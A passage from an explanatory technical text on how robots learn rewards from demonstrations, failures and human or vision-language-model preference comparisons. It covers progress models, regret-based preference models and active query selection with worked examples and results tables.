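| Without the 100 Meta-World demonstrations | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Video-Language Critic, a rival method | 0.62 | −0.18 |

As the researchers expected, removing the rewound videos harms the ranking of failures more than the estimates for successful videos. Position markers improve the first score and worsen the second, which suggests that the model has partly learned to track elapsed time.

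The competing model, Video-Language Critic, learns to score later frames higher than earlier ones. It follows progress in successful videos fairly well but tends to rank failed runs above successful ones. ReWiND's extra data doesn't explain the difference, since a version trained without the Open X-Embodiment recordings still scored 0.76 for ranking. But the two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking frames instead of predicting progress.

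Rewinding can imitate a failure only if the failure looks like success in reverse, as a dropped cup often does and spilled water doesn't. Zhang and colleagues argue that impossible sequences, such as water flowing back into a jug, do no harm because the robot will never encounter them in use. But the model still gets no example of a real spill. AIPoL has a related weakness with irreversible tasks.

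Lee and colleagues' model, RoboReward, scores a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), based on how it ends. They create failures without reversing anything, either by changing the instruction paired with a video or by cutting the video off before the task is finished. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. A vision-language model then checks whether each score fits its video.

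RoboReward scores only the end of an attempt, so a pause or a repaired mistake along the way does not create a wrong label. But the robot also can't learn from the score which moment went wrong.

The training set combines these examples with RoboArena, a collection of real successes and failures on one robot platform, scored by people. Lee and colleagues measured the average error on the five-point scale for a version with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network:

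| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without cut-off videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that artificial failures are needed for broad generalisation. However, the methods that produced the artificial failures for training also produced the failures in most of the benchmark, which weakens the evidence. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, training on artificial ones made almost no difference. But the training data already included real failures from that platform, so the result doesn't show whether artificial failures would help a robot that has no real failure data.

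### What real failures add

Real failures are hard to use because they have no obvious progress labels. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and then pushes it off the table, it's unclear how much of the task it had completed at each moment. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem with Robometer, which learns progress from successful recordings and also learns to pick the better of two recordings. When both have the same instruction and only one succeeded, the successful one counts as better, so nobody has to score the failure. Other comparisons use rewound videos and videos of different tasks.

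The training set has over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, plus videos of people. For testing, the researchers collected 976 new recordings at three institutions. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well the model ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 if every pair is in the right order and about 0 if the model is guessing.

| Training | Correlation with time in successful recordings | Kendall's $\tau$ |
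|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons, without failed recordings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first column barely changes, while the second doubles. A researcher who tested only on successful recordings would see no reason to prefer the third version. Comparisons produce most of the gain even without real failures, and adding real failures increases it further.

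A smaller test in simulation showed the same pattern. With 1,709 successful recordings, $\tau$ was 0.63 for progress alone and 0.74 with comparisons. It rose to 0.92 when the researchers added 1,929 failures. This also more than doubled the amount of data, so part of this gain may come from the extra data.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their data doesn't cover many rare or subtle failures. A camera also can't show how firmly a gripper is holding something, so Robometer may miss a weak grip until the object falls.

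### Do better scores make better robots?

All three groups used their models as the reward for training real robots, starting each time from a policy already trained on demonstrations.

| Reward model | Task | Success before | Success after | With a rival reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Five tasks with two small arms | 12% | 68% | 10% (Video-Language Critic) |
| RoboReward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 50% | 10% (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) |
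| RoboReward | Opening a drawer | 10% | 80% | 45% (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) |
| Robometer | A task with one stage | 20% | 85% | 55% (RoboReward) |
| Robometer | A task with two stages | 20% | 70% | 20% (RoboReward) |

The ReWiND robot trained for an hour on each of its tasks, which included folding a towel and opening a bin amid clutter. The Robometer robot needed at most 45 minutes for the task with one stage. The tasks and robots differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the three models.

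Lee and colleagues also trained a robot with a person judging success. It succeeded in 15 of 20 trials (75 per cent) with the toy and 90 per cent of trials with the drawer. Training with RoboReward led to 10 successes with the toy, a difference that could be due to chance.

RoboReward was designed to score finished attempts, but in the comparison with Robometer, Liang and colleagues also used it to guide the robot during an attempt and to decide when to stop. They report that it often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

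Robometer's larger dataset also matters. When the researchers trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, $\tau$ fell from 0.64 to 0.55, not far above the 0.50 of the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model.

A good progress model doesn't help every robot. Zhang and colleagues found that ReWiND didn't help when the starting policy confidently performed the wrong task. It also gave low scores to a recording of two arms successfully scrubbing a plate, probably because one arm hid the sponge and the public data contained no two-armed robots.

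### Values from a robot's own attempts

The robotics company Physical Intelligence learns values from what happens when its robots try the task. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, start with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot attempts the task, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. The reward is the same for every task:

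$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at any other step} \end{cases}$$

The penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$ is large, and there is no discounting. In a successful attempt, a frame's value label is therefore minus the number of steps the robot still needed. A second network learns to predict these labels from the images and the instruction.

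Within one successful attempt, the labels still rise at every step, even while the robot is fumbling. The network has to average over many attempts to detect a mistake. If robots that have dropped a shirt usually need 20 more steps and robots still holding it need 10, the network gives frames with a dropped shirt a value of about −20 and the others about −10. Attempts that end in failure lower the average further. The fraction $t/T$ doesn't reflect the extra steps, because it rises to 1 in every recording however long the robot took.

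The researchers then judge each action by its advantage, which compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with what the value network expected:

$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the robot is in a state worth −10 and $N = 5$. If it makes steady progress, it reaches a state worth −5, and the advantage is $-5 - 5 + 10 = 0$. If it pauses, it stays at −10, and the advantage is −5. If it drops the shirt and ends up at −20, the advantage is −15. Actions that cause pauses or mistakes therefore get a negative advantage.

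The policy trains on all the recorded actions, good and bad, each with a text label for positive or negative advantage. When the policy controls the robot, it always receives the positive label. The labelled actions replace a transition model because they show which movements led to better states. The researchers label every human correction as positive, assuming that experts always correct the robot well.

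The value network estimates $V^\pi$ for the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, not $V^*$. If the robot usually fails from a position, that position gets a low value, even if a more skilful robot could succeed from it. Amin and colleagues therefore repeat the cycle with new attempts.

Their robot has two arms and three cameras. The final version completed more than twice as many espressos and difficult laundry items per hour as the version trained on demonstrations of the task, with about half as many failures. It succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time on every task except the difficult laundry. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier version often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

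These results show that the whole system works, but not how much of the gain comes from learning values from failures. The researchers compared their method with two other ways of training a policy on the same data, and both produced policies that were slower at folding laundry. Training the value network without the failures would test how much they contribute.

### Many good recordings or a few bad ones

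DIVA needed eleven recordings, and AIPoL needed one for the pendulum. ReWiND used hundreds of thousands, and Robometer used more than a million. But ReWiND and Robometer can provide rewards for new tasks from a written description, while DIVA and AIPoL learn one task at a time and have only been tested on simple ones.

The public recordings didn't always replace local ones. Without its 100 demonstrations from Meta-World, ReWiND could hardly distinguish failures from successes there. Robometer did better in new settings, including on robots missing from its training data, so a larger and more varied collection may reduce the need for local recordings.

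People are also still needed after the recordings are finished. ReWiND needs someone to reset the scene and confirm each success. Robometer detects success itself but still needs someone to reset the scene. Amin and colleagues rely on people for labels, corrections and resets. The 1,200 attempts at folding the T-shirt, each limited to 200 seconds, could have taken up to 67 hours of robot time.

Good recordings also require someone who can do the task, and a task in which the state improves over time. When a bicycle stays upright, the last frame of the recording is no better than the first, so time order provides no useful comparisons. It provides many when the bicycle falls over, because later frames are worse than earlier ones.

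For tasks that do end at a goal, a designer could combine the two sources by running a poor controller on purpose to provide the failures missing from public collections. Robometer only needs one attempt labeled a success and another labeled a failure, so the states in the poor run wouldn't have to get steadily worse, as DIVA and AIPoL require. The run as a whole would just have to be worse than a successful one.

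## What does a person's comparison tell the robot?

A success or failure label doesn't show which of two successful runs is better, but a person who watches both can often tell. The person can also compare single moments within the runs. Wirth and colleagues distinguish preferences between two actions, between two states and between two whole trajectories.

### Actions, states and trajectories

An action preference ranks two actions in the same state. For instance, when the robot is three steps from the goal in the corridor, a person might rank stepping right above staying put. The robot takes the action that the person ranked highest, so the algorithm only has to generalise to states that nobody has judged. But the person has to foresee where each action leads in the long run, and somebody who can do that could probably steer the robot themselves.

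*Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, uses a simulator and a fixed policy so that the judge can compare outcomes instead of predicting them. The robot tries each action several times from the same state and follows the policy afterwards. The judge's answers show which action is better if the robot continues with that policy, which may be a poor one. The algorithm therefore improves the policy and repeats the comparisons.

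A state preference ranks two states, which may be far apart. Wirth and colleagues use a definition in which the preferred state offers at least one action that is better than every action available in the other. The person doesn't have to compare individual actions, but still has to judge what the robot could achieve from each state. The algorithm needs a transition model to turn the ranking into actions.

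With a trajectory preference, the person sees how both runs turned out and doesn't have to predict anything. This kind of comparison is the most common in research, although it requires the most work from the algorithm.

### Better now, or better from here on

A person who prefers one state to another may be comparing their short-term rewards or their long-term values. Suppose a delivery robot could be on dry pavement twenty steps from a customer's door or in mud two steps from it. The pavement has the higher reward because it is the better place to be now, but the mud has the higher value because it is the better place to continue from.

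Long-term judgments of all the states rank them by $V^*$, which is enough for the greedy policy when actions have deterministic effects. A robot that greedily followed the ranking from short-term judgments would stay on the pavement and never deliver anything.

To get a policy from short-term judgments, the robot has to add up rewards over time, and a ranking of states doesn't show how to do that. Wirth and colleagues point out that the ranking leaves open whether one visit to the best state is worth more than several visits to a slightly worse one. They also cite studies of people advising learning programs, which found feedback about immediate reward hard to use.

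Long-term judgments are not always enough either. Wirth and colleagues write that the robot only has to find the most preferred next state and make it as likely as possible. This rule can fail when outcomes depend on chance. In the earlier example with states worth 0, 6 and 10, a robot following this rule would pick the gamble because only the gamble can reach the best state, even though the sure action has the higher expected value.

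### Footholds for a four-legged robot

LittleDog is a small four-legged robot that several research groups have used to study walking on rough ground. *An Optimization Approach to Rough Terrain Locomotion* (Zucker, Bagnell and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that plans a series of footholds and then the body movements to reach them. The planner needs a cost for each foothold, and tuning these costs by hand takes a lot of careful work.

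A person compared footholds. As Wirth and colleagues describe the method, a Ranking SVM turned these comparisons into a score for each foothold, and a version of A* search used the scores to plan a route. The person could then pick any state the planner had reached and add more comparisons there.

These judgments are short-term, since they concern how good a place is to put a foot now. The planner has to add up the costs along a route, so the gaps between them matter when, for example, it compares a route with two good footholds and a poor one to a route with three fair ones.

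| Cost of a good, fair and poor foothold | Two good and one poor | Three fair | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 6 | Two good and one poor |
| 1, 2, 6 | 8 | 6 | Three fair |

Both sets of costs are consistent with everything the person said, so the comparisons don't determine which route is better. A person who sees the planned route can object to it and add comparisons, but more comparisons of the same kind still only give a ranking.

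LittleDog crossed a variety of rough terrains with this system. However, Zucker and colleagues also had the robot replan its whole route as it walked and gave it reflexes to help it recover from errors, so its success doesn't show how good the learned costs were.

The description of the terrain also affects how well the learned ranking works. Kalakrishnan, Buchli and colleagues (2009) learned a foothold ranking for LittleDog from footholds an expert demonstrated. Their algorithm also learned a small set of terrain templates to describe the ground around each foothold. These rankings performed better than those based on standard terrain features and generalised better to new terrain.

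### Chess positions with experts' marks

Strong chess players often annotate published games with standard symbols. Six symbols grade moves, from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move. Seven others grade positions, from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. The move symbols give preferences over actions, and the position symbols give long-term preferences over states.

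In chess, a good move doesn't always lead to a good position. An excellent move may only save a player from immediate defeat. A player who blunders by missing a checkmate may still be ahead. An algorithm that ranked positions by the quality of the move that led to them would make mistakes, so it can safely compare only moves made from the same position.

Wirth and Fürnkranz, in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, started with the symbols that grade moves. They found about 190,000 usable pairs of moves with different grades in a database with 86,767 annotated games. They played out both moves in each pair, looked ahead to a position with no captures pending, and ranked the two resulting positions. A Ranking SVM then learned weights for the 16 features that Cuckoo, an open-source chess program, uses to evaluate positions, including material difference and king safety.

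An evaluation function can agree with experts almost as often as a good one does and still lead to much weaker play. On comparisons left out of training, the learned function predicted the annotators' preference 65.1 per cent of the time, and Cuckoo's original function did so 66.2 per cent of the time. But the original program had an Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, of 2,966, while the learned versions reached roughly 2,520 to 2,640 and a program with random weights reached 2,332. A player with a 300-point Elo advantage should win about 85 per cent of the points.

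Wirth and Fürnkranz (2014), in *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases*, added 5.05 million comparisons from position symbols. They compared only positions from the same game, because one expert may call an advantage decisive when another would call it moderate. The position comparisons produced much stronger play than the move comparisons, but weaker play than Cuckoo's own function. Using a tenth of the games gave nearly the same strength as using all of them.

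The researchers suspected that annotators mark only interesting positions and skip obvious ones, such as those where a player has lost the queen for nothing. The algorithm therefore had few lopsided examples and undervalued material. But a chess program examines many lopsided positions as it looks ahead, so it must evaluate them correctly.

To test this explanation, Wirth and Fürnkranz took positions in which one side had a decisive advantage and removed another piece from the losing side. They ranked the new positions as even worse for that side. Adding these artificial comparisons improved the program at every amount of training data, which supports the explanation, although the original function remained stronger. With them included, the improvement levelled off at a quarter of the games, or about 2.1 million comparisons.

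A comparison also provides no information about a feature that has the same value in both positions. In the earlier chess study, one bishop feature was equal in 99.7 per cent of the pairs, and its learned weight was unstable.

### From scores to probabilities

The Ranking SVM treats a comparison as a constraint on two scores. The Bradley–Terry model, which Yang and colleagues applied to video frames, treats it as a random event whose probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

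$$P(A \text{ is preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

A score difference of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring option. A difference of 2 gives 88 per cent, and 3 gives 95 per cent. Elo ratings use the same curve in different units, with about 174 Elo points for each unit of score.

The algorithm picks the scores that make the observed choices most likely, by minimising the sum of $-\ln P$ over all comparisons. When the scores differ by 1, a choice that agrees with them adds 0.31 to the sum and a choice that contradicts them adds 1.31. When they differ by 5, a contradiction adds about 5, so one mistaken choice can strongly affect the fitted scores.

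Repeated choices can also show how large the gaps between scores are. If people prefer $A$ to $B$ 73 per cent of the time and $B$ to $C$ 88 per cent of the time, the gaps are 1 and 2, and the model predicts that people will prefer $A$ to $C$ 95 per cent of the time. A robot needs to know the size of these gaps when its actions have uncertain effects, and a strict order can't provide it. But if everybody always agrees on every pair, the choices show only the order.

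The gaps are meaningful only if people make fewer mistakes as the difference in quality grows. A gap measures how consistently people choose one option, which may not reflect how much the choice matters. For example, people may reliably prefer a smooth arm movement to a jerky one but often overlook a hairline crack in a glass. The model would then give the crack the smaller gap, even if the crack is much more serious.

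The method of learning from comparisons can also matter. In *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello*, Runarsson and Lucas (2014) tested several methods, including the Bradley–Terry model, on the same features of the board game. They found that strong performance depended heavily on how they applied preference learning.

### Which moment made the run better?

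When a person compares whole trajectories, the algorithm has to work out which states or actions were responsible for the choice. This is the credit assignment problem. A common solution gives each state a reward $\hat r$ and uses the sum as the trajectory's score:

$$u(\tau) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t)$$

Suppose that in one run a robot reaches for a jug, grips it firmly and pours a drink. In another, it reaches for the jug, grips it loosely and spills the drink. A person prefers the first run. Reaching for the jug appears in both sums and cancels out, so the algorithm learns only that

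$$\hat r(\text{firm}) + \hat r(\text{pour}) > \hat r(\text{loose}) + \hat r(\text{spill})$$

The person may care about the grip, the spill or both. A third run with a loose grip and a successful pour would help show which. Comparing it with the second run isolates the spill, and comparing it with the first isolates the grip. Choosing such comparisons well can save the person a lot of work.

Comparing runs of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, because it changes both sums by the same amount. But the constant can change the robot's behaviour if the robot can end a run early. The robot may prefer to keep going if the reward at every step is positive, and to stop if it is negative.

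The sum also assumes that the person's judgment depends only on what the robot represents in its state. If the person dislikes a run because the motor was noisy and the robot has no microphone, the algorithm will attribute the dislike to something else. Wirth and colleagues describe an alternative that scores a whole run from a few summary features, such as how much time the arm spent close to a person, so the credit doesn't have to be divided among steps. But somebody has to choose these features, and the robot can't use the score to judge a single step.

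The reward-based approach has scaled best. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues fitted a neural network for $\hat r$ with the Bradley–Terry model. Wirth and colleagues report that their method outperformed leading methods that had access to the numerical reward in several simulated tasks, but required several hundred preferences. On simpler problems, typical methods needed 5 to 40.

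Runs that start in different states are also hard to compare, because a person may prefer one only because it started in a better state. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle this. They suggested taking the value of the starting state into account, so that the comparison would measure how well the robot acted from that state.

### Reward collected, or closeness to the best?

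That suggestion anticipated a dispute over what people judge when they compare short clips. The usual assumption is that they add up the reward within each clip. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed that people judge regret, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. If actions have certain effects, the regret of a clip that runs from $s_0$ to $s_n$ is

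$$V^*(s_0) - \left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t r(s_t) + \gamma^n V^*(s_n)\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is the reward collected before the last state plus the reward that can still be collected from that state on. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes that people judge by this total, without subtracting it from the value of the starting state.

In the corridor, all three assumptions can lead to different answers. Each clip below lasts two steps and ends before the robot reaches the goal.

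| Clip | Steps to the goal | Reward in the clip | Reward plus what can follow | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing | 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Waiting far away | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0.590 | 0.139 |
| Waiting nearby | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.171 |

The advancing robot and the robot waiting far away collect the same reward, but the first ends nearer the goal. A person who judges by regret prefers it. If the algorithm assumes that the person added up rewards, it has to conclude that

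$$\hat r(2) + \hat r(1) > 2\,\hat r(3)$$

where the number in brackets is the distance to the goal. At least one of the nearer squares must then have a higher reward than the far one, although the true reward is 0 on all three. A robot trained on this reward may linger near the goal to keep collecting it, like the robot that received its progress as a reward.

More comparisons make the conflict worse. Judged by regret, waiting far away is better than waiting one or two steps from the goal, because a delay loses more value when the goal is close. Fitting this preference would require $\hat r(3)$ to be higher than both $\hat r(2)$ and $\hat r(1)$, which contradicts the inequality above, so no reward that depends only on the square can fit all of these judgments.

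The opposite mistake is also possible. A person who counts only reward has no preference between advancing and waiting far away. If the algorithm assumes this person judges by regret, it will learn that waiting is as good as advancing, and the robot may stand still.

Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a simple grid game. Regret predicted these choices better than summed reward did, and rewards learned under the regret assumption led to policies that matched people's wishes better. This is direct evidence against the usual assumption that people compare summed reward. But the participants had learned the game's rewards beforehand, so they could recognise good play more easily than somebody watching an unfamiliar robot.

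The later paper *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox et al., 2023) helps explain why the usual assumption often works anyway. If people judge by regret and the algorithm learns a reward for each pair of state and action, those rewards approximate each action's advantage, which is its value minus the best action's value. Three steps from the goal, stepping right has an advantage of 0, staying has −0.073 and stepping left has −0.139. A robot that treats these numbers as rewards still walks to the goal, because every action that doesn't move it closer has a negative reward.

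The unknown constant can invalidate this result. If the algorithm adds 0.2 to every number, walking to the goal gives a return of $0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 = 0.542$ and ends the run. Staying put gives 0.127 per step forever, for a return of 1.27. The robot would therefore never finish, even though the new numbers fit all comparisons between clips of equal length as well as the old ones did.

Marklund and Van Roy object that regret depends on the person knowing what the best behaviour is. For example, a person might wrongly think a door is locked and so prefer a robot that walks away from it. An algorithm that assumes the person judges regret correctly may infer that the person dislikes what is behind the door. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions, their model can separate the person's goals from such beliefs.

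The designer can also influence how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed people the quantities that a preference model assumes they use, trained them to follow the model, or changed the wording of the question. All three brought people's choices closer to the model's predictions. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that a model tested with one question fits choices collected with another.

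### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can compare images of the robot in the person's place. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), Wang, Sun and colleagues gave a model pairs of images from the robot's attempts, along with a written goal such as opening a drawer. The model described the images and chose the one closer to the goal, or marked the pair as undecided. The algorithm discarded the undecided pairs, fitted a reward to the rest with the Bradley–Terry model and trained a policy on that reward.

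Wang and colleagues asked for comparisons because numerical scores from these models tend to be noisy and inconsistent. In simulated tasks that included moving solid objects and folding cloth, their method outperformed earlier ones that used large models to generate rewards. However, judging which image is closer to the goal amounts to judging which state has the higher value, and the method uses this judgment as a reward. The robot can therefore learn to linger near the goal here too.

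A single image also doesn't show the path the robot took. In *VARP*, Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) drew that path onto the final image of each attempt. They report that this made the model's preferences about 15 to 20 per cent more accurate on Meta-World tasks. Combined with a change to the reward training, drawing the path led to success rates of around 70 to 80 per cent, compared with less than 50 per cent for standard methods.

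People can also label only the difficult pairs. In *Preference VLM* (2025), Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues let a vision-language model label most pairs and sent the uncertain ones to people. On Meta-World tasks, the robots did at least as well as those trained with leading methods, with up to half as many human labels.

The 2026 evidence from real robots is mixed. Robometer put about 82 per cent of pairs in the right order ($\tau$ = 0.64, assuming no ties), but the models that Tian and colleagues tested performed close to chance on tool use.

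More comparisons don't correct a consistent error. If a vision-language model always fails to detect a loose grip, using it to compare more pairs will only make the algorithm more confident in the wrong reward.

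## Which comparison should the robot ask for next?

Every comparison takes up a person's time, so it matters which behaviours the robot shows. Choosing them is like designing an experiment to measure what the person wants. An algorithm can choose the comparison that reveals the most about the person's reward function or the one that leads to a good policy soonest, and these are sometimes different comparisons.

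### A new behaviour against the best so far

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, worked out how to choose queries for preference-based policy learning, a method they had introduced in 2011 with robot swarms in mind. It repeats three steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The person says whether the new behaviour is better than the best one so far.
3. The algorithm updates its estimate of what the person prefers and picks the next policy.

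The policy is a neural network, and a tiny change to its weights may make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and spend the rest of the run somewhere else. Similar networks can therefore need very different scores, so the algorithm searches among networks but scores their behaviour. It groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each run by the share of time spent in each cluster, such as $u = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. A Ranking SVM then learns cluster weights $w$ that give preferred runs higher scores $\langle w, u \rangle$.

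Nobody has to design these features, but they leave out the order of events. A robot that finds its charger and then wanders off can have the same description as one that wanders first and then finds the charger.

The 2011 version picked policies that combined a high estimated score with a difference from earlier runs. But its Ranking SVM gives a weight of 0 to any cluster that no run has visited, so the estimated score provides no reason to explore. APRIL (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning) instead considers all the weights that agree with the answers so far. For a new run $u$ and the best run so far $u^*$, it computes the expected utility of selection:

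$$\text{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max\left(\langle w, u\rangle,\ \langle w, u^*\rangle\right)\right]$$

The person keeps whichever run is better, so each possible $w$ contributes the higher of the two scores.

Suppose four reward functions are equally likely and the best run so far scores 5 under all of them. Run A scores 6 under two functions and 4 under the other two. Run B scores 10 under one function and 3 under the other three, so its average is lower, 4.75 against 5. But the robot can keep the earlier run if the person prefers it, so run B's expected utility of selection is (10 + 5 + 5 + 5)/4 = 6.25, against 5.5 for run A. The robot therefore shows run B.

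Averaging over every possible $w$ takes too much computation, so APRIL trains the Ranking SVM twice for each candidate, once as if the person had preferred the new run and once as if they had preferred the old one. It uses these two sets of weights in place of all the others, and an answer counts for more if it fits easily with the earlier ones. In a test with random target weights, this shortcut came close to a direct estimate from 10,000 samples, although the match got worse as the number of features rose from 10 to 100.

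### Simulated answers, then a real robot

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on the mountain car and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the policy sets a patient's drug dose over twelve months. A program made all the comparisons. For the car, it chose the run that reached the hilltop sooner or, if neither reached it, the run that came closer. For the patient, it chose the run with the lower sum of tumour size and drug toxicity at the end.

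Averaged over 101 runs, APRIL needed about 15 rankings on each problem to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert's trajectory. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a general-purpose search algorithm, didn't catch up in that time. The researchers concluded that a couple of dozen rankings are enough to learn a competent policy. But their program's rankings were always accurate and consistent, so the result applies to a person whose answers are always right.

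In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag tried a successor called MAY on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The e-puck had to reach a stationary robot whose lights were on, a simplified form of docking. They supplied a transition model and divided the possible views by hand into 16 states: five distances in each of three directions, plus one for "nothing in sight". After each run of 80 steps, the person activated the robot's front sensors for "better", its back sensors for "worse" or its side sensors for "neither".

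The researchers repeated the experiment five times, and each time the robot had learned to reach its target after five answers. They gave the answers themselves and still made mistakes. One wrong answer raised the score of "nothing in sight" above all the others and misled the robot, which recovered after the next answer.

MAY allows for such mistakes by assuming that the person answers correctly when the two scores differ by more than a threshold, and less and less reliably below it. Since nobody knows the threshold, the algorithm averages over all values from 0 to a maximum $M$. If the better run leads by $z$, with $z$ no larger than $M$, the person picks it with probability

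$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1 + \ln\frac{M}{z}\right)$$

A lead of half of $M$ gives 92 per cent, and a lead of a tenth of $M$ gives 67 per cent.

A simulated grid of 25 squares, where the robot's moves failed half the time, was harder. After 60 answers from a program, about a quarter of the 41 learning runs still hadn't learned the target behaviour. The researchers suspect this was partly because the program favoured the run that reached the goal first and gave no credit for staying there.

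### How much can one answer reveal?

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If four reward functions are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits, because two well-chosen, error-free answers can identify the right one. The information gain of a query is the average amount by which its answer reduces this uncertainty.

If two of the four functions favour the first behaviour and two favour the second, either answer leaves two possibilities. This cuts the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, so the query yields 1 bit. If only one function favours the first behaviour, the person picks that behaviour a quarter of the time, which identifies the function. Otherwise, three possibilities remain, with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the query yields 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

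The binary entropy function gives the same results directly from the probability $p$ that the person picks the first behaviour:

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $h(0.5) = 1$ and $h(0.25) = 0.81$. A two-way comparison can yield at most 1 bit on average, although an unlikely answer can reveal more. Twenty such comparisons have only $2^{20}$ possible sequences of answers, so they can distinguish at most about a million possibilities.

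Because of this limit, the six answers in the e-puck experiment can't have singled out a policy on their own. With 16 states and five actions, there are about 150 billion policies, but six answers with three options each have only 729 possible outcomes. The handmade states and the transition model supplied much of the knowledge, because they let the algorithm compute a good policy for any reward function it was considering.

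Wrong answers reduce the gain. If the person picks the worse behaviour 10 per cent of the time, the two-and-two query yields only 0.53 bits. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, use the general formula

$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\right]$$

where $H$ is entropy and $r$ is a possible reward function. The first term is high when the algorithm can't predict the answer. The second is high when the person would be unsure even if the algorithm knew their reward function exactly. Subtracting it favours queries that are easy to answer.

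Without the second term, the algorithm could show the person the same behaviour twice, since nobody can predict which copy they will pick. Bıyık and colleagues prove that such a query has an information gain of 0, the lowest possible, and point out that some earlier methods could produce it.

The table applies this formula to runs A and B from the APRIL example and to two poor runs, C and D, using the Bradley–Terry model for the person's mistakes. Run C scores 4 under the first two reward functions and 0 under the others, and run D does the reverse.

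| Query | Gain without mistakes | Gain with mistakes | Expected score of the better run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far or run A | 1 bit | 0.16 bits | 5.5 |
| Best so far or run B | 0.81 bits | 0.51 bits | 6.25 |
| Run C or run D | 1 bit | 0.87 bits | 4 |

Run A is always within one point of the best run so far, so the person often picks the wrong one and the robot learns little from the answer. Run B divides the reward functions less evenly, but it differs more from the best run, so the answers are more reliable. The robot learns the most from comparing runs C and D, although both are worse than the best run it already has.

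### Rewards that aren't weighted sums

APRIL and MAY score a run as a weighted sum of its features, which restricts what they can learn. In an experiment by Bıyık and colleagues, a robot arm plays a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, and the reward depends on the speed and angle of the shot. In a weighted sum, more speed is either always better or always worse, and the same is true of the angle, so the best shot is at an extreme of what the robot can do. No choice of weights can represent a preference for a target in the middle. A designer could add the distance to each target as a feature, but would have to know where the targets are.

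A Gaussian process assumes that shots with similar features have similar rewards, without fixing the shape of the reward function in advance. It measures similarity with a Gaussian kernel like AIPoL's. When a person prefers one shot to another, the estimated reward tends to rise for shots similar to the preferred one and fall for shots similar to the other. Estimates for shots unlike either one change little and remain uncertain. The algorithm uses this uncertainty to compute the information gain of the next query.

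Bıyık and colleagues tested the method with ten people. Each person gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9, which the robot didn't know, and answered 15 queries for each of three methods. The robot then made the shot that each method had learned, and the person rated it from 1 to 9.

| Reward model | Queries | Correct predictions on new pairs | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Most informative | 74% | 6.9 |
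| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum | Most informative | 62% | 3.4 |

Choosing the queries well raised the rating by 1.8 points, while replacing the weighted sum with a Gaussian process raised it by 3.5. The task suits the Gaussian process, however, because it includes targets that a weighted sum can't favour. The accuracy figures come from only five test pairs per person.

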